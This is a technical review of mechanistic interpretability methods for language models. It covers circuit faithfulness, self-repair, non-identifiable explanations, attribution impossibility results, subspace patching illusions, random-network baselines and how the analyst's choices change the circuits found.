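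The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics word problems. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one; guessing would score 50.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
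| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain useful information about errors, especially in arithmetic, where the best method that did not use graphs scored 76.5. But most of what a classifier learned on one task did not help on another. The classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a simple method based on the model's output logits, which scored 62.6. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance on arithmetic and word problems, but less on Boolean expressions.

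Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different kinds of reasoning produce distinct patterns of computation. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't establish that the model makes its mistakes in different ways. The statistics describe the overall shape of a graph, not what its features represent. Word problems contain more varied language than arithmetic expressions, so even their correct steps may produce graphs unlike those an arithmetic classifier was trained on. The labels also come from different sources, since a program checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps, while a larger language model judged the word problems and people reviewed a substantial share of its judgements.

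A case study gives more direct evidence about one mistake. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They had therefore identified a cause of the error as well as a sign of it. To show that two tasks fail in the same way, researchers would need to find a feature that causes mistakes in both.

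## Different mechanisms that fit the same evidence

Comparing how a model solves two tasks requires knowing how it solves each one, but conflicting explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Two explanations conflict if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

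*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two ways in which identifiability can fail:

- Underspecification means that the evidence puts too few constraints on the explanation. The shop till is an example, because three different methods of adding fit the same prices and totals.
- Overdetermination means that the model is redundant. It has several pathways, and each is enough to produce the behaviour.

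Underspecification mainly affects methods based on inputs and outputs, or on predicting something from a model's activations. Researchers can reduce it by restricting which explanations they allow. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and researchers need more targeted interventions to reduce it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is redundant, because its Backup Name Movers copy the right name when the analyst switches off the Name Movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that self-repair can make an important component look unimportant.

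Suppose that in a normal run, a Name Mover adds 3 to the logit difference *D* and a backup head adds nothing. When the analyst switches off the Name Mover, the backup head adds 2.5. *D* therefore falls by only 0.5, although all of *D* originally came from the Name Mover.

Self-repair can also make an inactive component look essential. If a circuit's only head is the backup head, that head takes over from the excluded Name Mover and *D* is 2.5. If *D* is 0 when every component is replaced, the circuit has a faithfulness of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, even though the backup head contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

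"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" works through an even simpler case. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if at least one node is 1, so it always equals X. To test a circuit, the analyst sets the nodes outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A,B} all reproduce the output for both inputs. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A,B} but gives no way to choose between {A} and {B}, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

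Intervening on A and B separately shows which circuit is correct. If the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A,B}. In this example, the analyst knew which interventions would distinguish the circuits. In a language model, some pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

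### Bracket matching with almost any attention pattern

Even when researchers know what a correct algorithm must do, the attention weights may not show how the model does it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies sequences of matching brackets such as "[()]". A program can process these with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching bracket arrives, so the top bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. An attention head could do something similar by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found such patterns in trained models.

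Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer Transformer doesn't need this pattern. They assume that the first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no effect on which brackets may follow. To predict correctly at every length, the second layer must therefore make the pair's two contributions cancel:

w(open) · v(open) + w(close) · v(close) = 0

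Here w is the attention weight on a bracket before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and v is the bracket's value, with its mean subtracted. The condition applies to the products of w and v, so the weights can vary widely if the values compensate. For example, a head can give every position the same weight if v(close) = −v(open). Only the unmatched brackets then remain in the sum, and the MLP block can find the deepest one. A model with uniform attention can therefore solve the task.

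Wen and colleagues trained Transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their attention patterns usually didn't resemble a stack. The patterns also varied between models trained from 40 random initialisations. On the same sequence, the average sum of squared differences between attention weights was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. When the first layer supplied only each bracket's type and depth in a fixed form, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends on how constrained the rest of the model is.

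These models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Many of them had therefore probably not learned a fully general algorithm. Training them to make matched brackets cancel improved their performance on long sequences.

Single weight matrices can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a large enough random Transformer can almost always produce close approximations of two different smaller Transformers, with any one chosen matrix exactly the same in both approximations. Both results are objections to interpreting one part in isolation. Wen and colleagues say that these results don't contradict research that traces a whole circuit in a particular model.

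### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether studying the whole network solves the problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It isn't a Transformer, but it is small enough to try every possible circuit. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including:

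(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

The researchers first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then interpreted each circuit by looking for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its inputs and activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such readings, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

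A single neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical functions, because the analyst has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is 0.1 when both are off, 0.5 when only one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as 1, but AND if the cut-off is 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. This search used a stricter causal test, in which replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found that 159 ways of assigning the values to neurons passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

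As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had only one circuit with one interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

These totals would exaggerate the disagreement if many of the circuits differed by only a connection or two. But two different algorithms also fitted the network, so the problem isn't limited to small variations in the circuits. The results for several gates suggest that there might be fewer alternative explanations for a language model that performs many tasks, because it has less spare capacity, but nobody can check this by trying every circuit in one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten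 zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a model, but finding out whether the model carries digits when it adds requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

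### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Different mechanisms can also fit the same input scores, and for some methods there is a mathematical proof of this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

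The theorem concerns what we can infer from such scores about the model's behaviour near the actual input. For example, someone might want to know whether a higher credit score would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1, and compare two models:

- Model P outputs x.
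- Model Q outputs 3x until x reaches ½, and 2 − x after that.

Models P and Q both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete attribution method gives the input x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises P's output and lowers Q's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input, as long as the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about. The possible models must include sufficiently many piecewise linear functions, a condition that ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet. Suppose a user tries to tell two behaviours apart using only the scores. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly, in the least favourable model for each. Then:

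*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so using the scores is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The AND and OR filters were two different rules with the same scores, and the theorem shows that such ambiguity is unavoidable for this type of method and question.

The scores can still correctly describe the change from the baseline, as they do for P and Q. The theorem also doesn't apply to simple gradients, which correctly show whether a sufficiently small change affects the output. All these methods work if the model is linear.

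The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The researchers did not test language models. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, although they say it extends to discrete inputs with enough possible values.

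They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. For example, a user might ask whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution. The method ranks components, and the ranking stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so the scores don't have to add up to a particular total. More importantly, the analyst trains the scores on the question of interest, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues call for.

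This is a good reply to the theorem, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If either of two duplicate heads is enough to keep the model's answer correct, a circuit with either head meets the training objective equally well. A method can therefore meet its training objective while several mechanisms remain possible.

### The subspace patching illusion

Interventions inside a model can create a different problem, by making the model compute its answer in a way that it normally doesn't. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and **a** and **b** are the activations on two prompts, patching from the first prompt into the second gives:

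**b** + (**v** · **a** − **v** · **b**) **v**

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but always stays at 0. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

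Suppose the analyst runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, but the analyst could mistake this for evidence that the network stores its input along that direction.

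The researchers looked for this in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that has the desired effect on the output when patched. They wanted a direction that represents which of the two names in an indirect object prompt comes first. They searched in the layer 8 MLP block, which contributes little to the known circuit, and in the residual stream just after it, which carries the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers.

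The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average, and a negative value means it grew stronger.

| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
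| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, although that part does nothing by itself. In the residual stream direction, removing the part that doesn't directly affect the Name Movers' queries makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream direction is faithful and the MLP direction is an illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

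Such directions are probably common. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected. The block might instead represent the name's position in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because most MLP blocks between two communicating components would have to do the same.

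In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's real representations often have disconnected parts, so finding one is a fact about the model's geometry and doesn't make the direction an illusion. They add that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

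The third objection is that the test would reject even h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that direction and repeat the patch from 5 into 1 with the shortened vector that remains, which gives an output of only 1.8. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Restoring that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

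Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of h₃. Their case is stronger in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP block gives independent evidence that the block doesn't normally carry the signal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this comparison with the whole state as a general check on learned directions. They prove that the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the MLP block above, the rest would have an effect of about −8% − 46.7% ≈ −55%.

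The usual DAS training objective often causes this excess because it keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with this objective found a direction in the last state before the output that moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not enough to show that a learned direction is a better explanation. Even the residual stream direction in GPT-2, which has better support, had a somewhat larger effect than the whole state.

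### Findings from random networks

If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing, the same finding in a trained network is weak evidence. Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision. Some methods still produced plausible-looking maps after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

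"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" extends the argument to methods that study a model's internals. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

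The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers don't correct for running many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several conflicting explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers predict a concept from a model's activations and conclude that the model computes it.

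A comparison with random networks mainly helps with the last kind. The researchers apply the same method to *B* copies of the network with random weights, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tests this on probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of this information is already in the words and is still there after passing through random layers, so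 a probe can find it even if the network did nothing to compute it.

Some findings do hold up when the trained model is compared with one whose layers have random weights. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% for probes on the output of random layers, while probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random ones. Training had therefore added or preserved geographical information beyond what random layers pass on.

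More than one explanation can pass the test. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the output perfectly. If random versions of the network rarely contain such circuits, both explanations will pass, and testing more random versions won't help choose between them. The researcher needs an experiment on the original network for which the two explanations predict different results, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The paper recommends that, until then, researchers report every explanation that still fits.

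## How the analyst's choices change the explanation

Two researchers who study the same task in the same model can find different circuits because they set up their analyses differently. Before seeing any result, an analyst has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | Typical options | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Output to measure | Probability of the right answer, or a logit difference | Probability can hide parts that work against the answer |
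| Corrupted prompt | Swapped names, unrelated names or random noise | A part scores zero if its output is the same on both prompts |
| Type of ablation | Zero, an average, or the value from a corrupted prompt | Zero removes information that the other two keep |
| Scoring method | Exact patching, or an approximation such as EAP-IG or RelP | Different methods rank the same parts differently |
| Metric for the circuit | Run the circuit alone, or remove it from the model | A circuit can pass one test and fail the other |
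| Size cut-off | The top 10 connections, or the top 10,000 | A strict cut-off can leave out whole stages of the computation |

### The output and the corrupted prompt

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested the first two choices on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They restored one attention head at a time in a corrupted run and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

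Measuring the probability of the correct name detected only one of the two Negative Name Movers, the heads that lower that name's logit. The probability was already only about 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. The other head scored −0.022, which didn't reach the cut-off of about −0.027 for a negative effect. A logit difference has no lower bound, and measuring it detected both heads.

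Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they added random noise to the landmark's embedding in GPT-2 XL, the MLP blocks around layer 16 stood out. When they swapped in another landmark, there was no clear peak. Noise doesn't always give the sharper result, and they suspect that it disrupts the model in unintended ways. On indirect object prompts, for example, noise made the Name Movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names instead of favouring the right one.

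The explanation also depends on which word the analyst corrupts. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three Name Movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

### What replaces the rest of the model

To test a circuit, the analyst has to replace the activity of everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure. They then repeated the test of the indirect object circuit, which had originally reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, and changed one detail at a time:

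- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from one three-name prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered it.
- Running the test at all token positions, instead of the ones the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name prompts raised it.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which used individual connections and specified positions, had a median score well above 100%.

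The result also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after calculating the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are both 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

A few scores on single prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues found this concerning, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such values are largely harmless. They tend to occur when the full model shows little of the behaviour on that prompt, so calculating the score means dividing by a number close to zero. This explains the outliers better than it explains the spread among ordinary prompts, where the middle half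 of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays shows why the choice of replacement values matters. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, the model was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% in this second test. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

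Results for newer models also depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) fine-tuned models so that small circuits could carry out a task. On a task about completing Python documentation, the final circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B reached accuracies of 97% and 100% when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt. When the replacements were averages, circuits for this task in the same two models scored 0%, although one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 92%. Zeros can be even more disruptive. In the word-frequency experiments on Pythia, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that setting the excluded connections to zero cut accuracy to 0.5% or less in every model with at least 410 million parameters.

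Which connections belong in a circuit can depend on the type of ablation, even when the program the model runs is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny Transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so under zero ablation the connection has to be in the circuit. If the analyst instead replaces the connection's value with its value from another prompt, nothing changes, so the connection can be left out.

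An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and gave three search methods lower scores for missing parts of it, although all three replaced activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. An analyst should replace activations with zeros if the indirect object circuit is meant to include whatever decides that a name comes next, or with averages over prompts that all call for a name if that decision is taken for granted.

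### Scores and cut-offs

Circuits that perform equally well can contain almost entirely different connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared circuits found with seven combinations of settings in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. In one task, the model had to complete a date range with a year later than the one in the prompt. Two of the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so they seem equally good. But one had 28 connections and the other 10, and they shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). The two analyses differed in whether they summed the scores across prompts or took the median, and in what they used to replace activations.

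A connection's effect also varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If only connections that score above a threshold are kept, small differences in score can change which ones are in the circuit. With a threshold of 0.050, a connection that scores 0.051 on one sample of prompts and 0.049 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second.

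### Thousands of analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven kinds of choice together to see how often the resulting explanations disagreed. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and took every setting from a published implementation. Mahale registered the plan in advance so that the results could not influence the choice of settings.

The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven objectives for scoring connections crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

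A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominated, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. This allows nine different statements. If *N* is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that led to statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is:

disagreement = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

For example, if three of five analyses said "early" and two said "late", 6 of the 10 possible pairs would disagree, or 60%.

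In the study, each circuit supported one of nine statements, and 73.2% of pairs of circuits supported different ones. The maximum possible is about 89%, which would occur if all nine statements were equally common. The most common statement, that early layers dominate a distributed circuit, was supported by 41.1% of the circuits, and the second, that late layers dominate a sparse circuit, by 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

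Circuits with different connections might still do the same job, as in the cases of phantom specialisation, so Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

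### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and this difference in size explains much of the disagreement. Of the 3,107 circuits that led to the "early layers" statement, 2,692 had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and no circuit of those sizes led to a different statement. The two most common statements therefore conflict partly because they describe very different amounts of the model. Differences in size also lower the overlap between circuits. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1% with it.

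When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, or 27.1% if the statement mentioned only the layers. But this average includes the two largest sizes, where there was no disagreement. At the eight smaller sizes, disagreement ranged from 34% to 58%, so the average understates the problem for the circuits small enough for a person to realistically inspect.

Discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, which disagreed in 42.3% of pairs. The search therefore finds real information about the model. The advantage came from circuits with up to 200 connections. Larger random circuits agreed at least as often as discovered ones did, because a large random draw touches nearly every component and always leads to the same statement.

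Some of the disagreement is between circuits that many analysts would reject before trying to interpret them. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size had an accuracy of about 51%, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve.

The rule for choosing a circuit's size discarded 52.3% of the combinations, including 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% figure describes this unbalanced set, for one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M.

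Mahale designed the statements to resemble the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what that documentation must contain, and the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim based on a circuit only if enough defensible analyses support it, with a minimum of between 80% and 95% depending on how strict the regulator is. The most common statement had the support of 41% of analyses.

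### What standard settings can fix

Shared standards would prevent some errors. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, and using realistic corrupted prompts rather than noise. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form the analyst specified, so if the circuit is made of connections, the test should replace connections.

Better scoring methods can also make circuits more stable. Wu and colleagues propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. Instead of multiplying the average gradient by the total change in an activation, it multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

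CEAP = Σₖ gradientₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then to 4, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, the amount the output changed. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits changed about as much as EAP-IG's or less when the researchers drew a new sample of prompts.

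Analysts can measure the remaining instability by repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. In their experiments, the average was 0.561.

A standard set of prompts would make results easier to reproduce, but it could hide real variation in the model. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. An analyst who used templates from only one group would get a consistent result but miss the other group's circuits.

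Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made one of the choices in the same way:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for the circuit | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

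The choice of metric has the largest effect, but most pairs still disagree when they use the same metric. Requiring circuits of the same size would increase agreement more than holding any single choice in the table constant, though much of that gain comes from circuits too large to inspect.

If every choice were fixed, analysts would no longer disagree, because they would all run the same calculation. Their agreement would show that the calculation is repeatable, but it wouldn't make the explanation identifiable. Two analysts of the compiled Transformer could use different types of ablation and report different circuits without either making a mistake, because one counts finding the token positions as part of the task and the other doesn't.

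## What each kind of evidence allows one to claim

Even if analysts agreed on all their settings, readers could still draw the wrong conclusions from the results. Some mistakes come from how the scores look on the page, and others from treating a score as evidence for more than it supports.

### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Researchers usually present token scores as highlighted text, with a stronger colour for a higher score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read these colours. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English online reviews. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive. The colours were random, so someone who relied only on them would have no reason to rate long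 words differently from short ones.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but word length and sentiment also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The researchers suggest that they rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that participants were partly judging which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important.

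Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings both times, but most other effects were less consistent. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the word-length effect again with Wikipedia texts and SHAP scores, along with an effect of neighbouring words.

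Using bar charts instead of highlighting removed the influence of word length. A chart is less likely to help a reader who is sure that a full stop can't matter. The participants in the 2022 study were laypeople judging explanations of classifiers, so researchers who study language models may be more careful. But the results show that a faithful explanation can still mislead, because readers adjust it towards what they find plausible.

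### Five claims about 36 + 59

After reading a score correctly, a researcher must still decide what it is evidence for. Two-digit addition is a useful example because Ameisen and colleagues proposed a specific mechanism for it from their graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which one path estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit. The table lists five claims one might make about such a mechanism, from weakest to strongest.

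| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A part scores highly under one method | The calculation, with all its settings | Repeating the calculation gives the last-digit feature a low score |
| Changing the part changes the output | An intervention in the original model, compared with similar changes to random parts | Suppressing the last-digit feature affects the answer no more than suppressing random features |
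| A set of parts is enough on these inputs | A run on a stated set of prompts with everything outside the set replaced | With only the two paths intact, the model no longer answers 95 |
| The model follows a stated algorithm | Interventions for which rival algorithms predict different outputs | Changing the last-digit feature produces the answer that a rival algorithm predicts |
| The model follows that algorithm on new inputs | The same interventions on new prompts, with the parts and predictions fixed in advance | The model still adds correctly when the numbers are in words, but the interventions no longer have the predicted effects |

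A high attribution score is the result of one method's calculation, so a low score from another method doesn't refute it. The score also doesn't predict the effect of changing the input. According to Sarpong and Commey, published papers have claimed that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's score. No standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions.

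An intervention needs to be compared with the same intervention on random parts of the model, because any large disruption can spoil an answer. If suppressing a feature has no effect, the model may still use that feature in normal runs, since another part could have compensated for its loss. If suppressing it does affect addition, the feature may matter just as much for subtraction or school science questions, so a claim that it is specific to addition needs a separate test.

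To show that the two paths are enough, the researcher has to keep them and replace everything else. Suppressing features one group at a time doesn't show this. Rai and colleagues have this kind of evidence for the addition circuit they found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but it doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, because another set of parts might be able to do the same computation.

To test a proposed algorithm, a researcher needs an experiment whose result could favour a competing algorithm. Suppose we replace the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" with the one for "a number ending in 1 plus a number ending in 2". If the model combines a last digit with a separate estimate of the sum, the last digit becomes 3, the estimate stays near 92, and the answer should be 93. If the model adds digits from right to left and uses this feature for both the last digit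 and the carry, it no longer carries a 1, so the tens digit is 3 + 5 = 8 and the answer should be 83.

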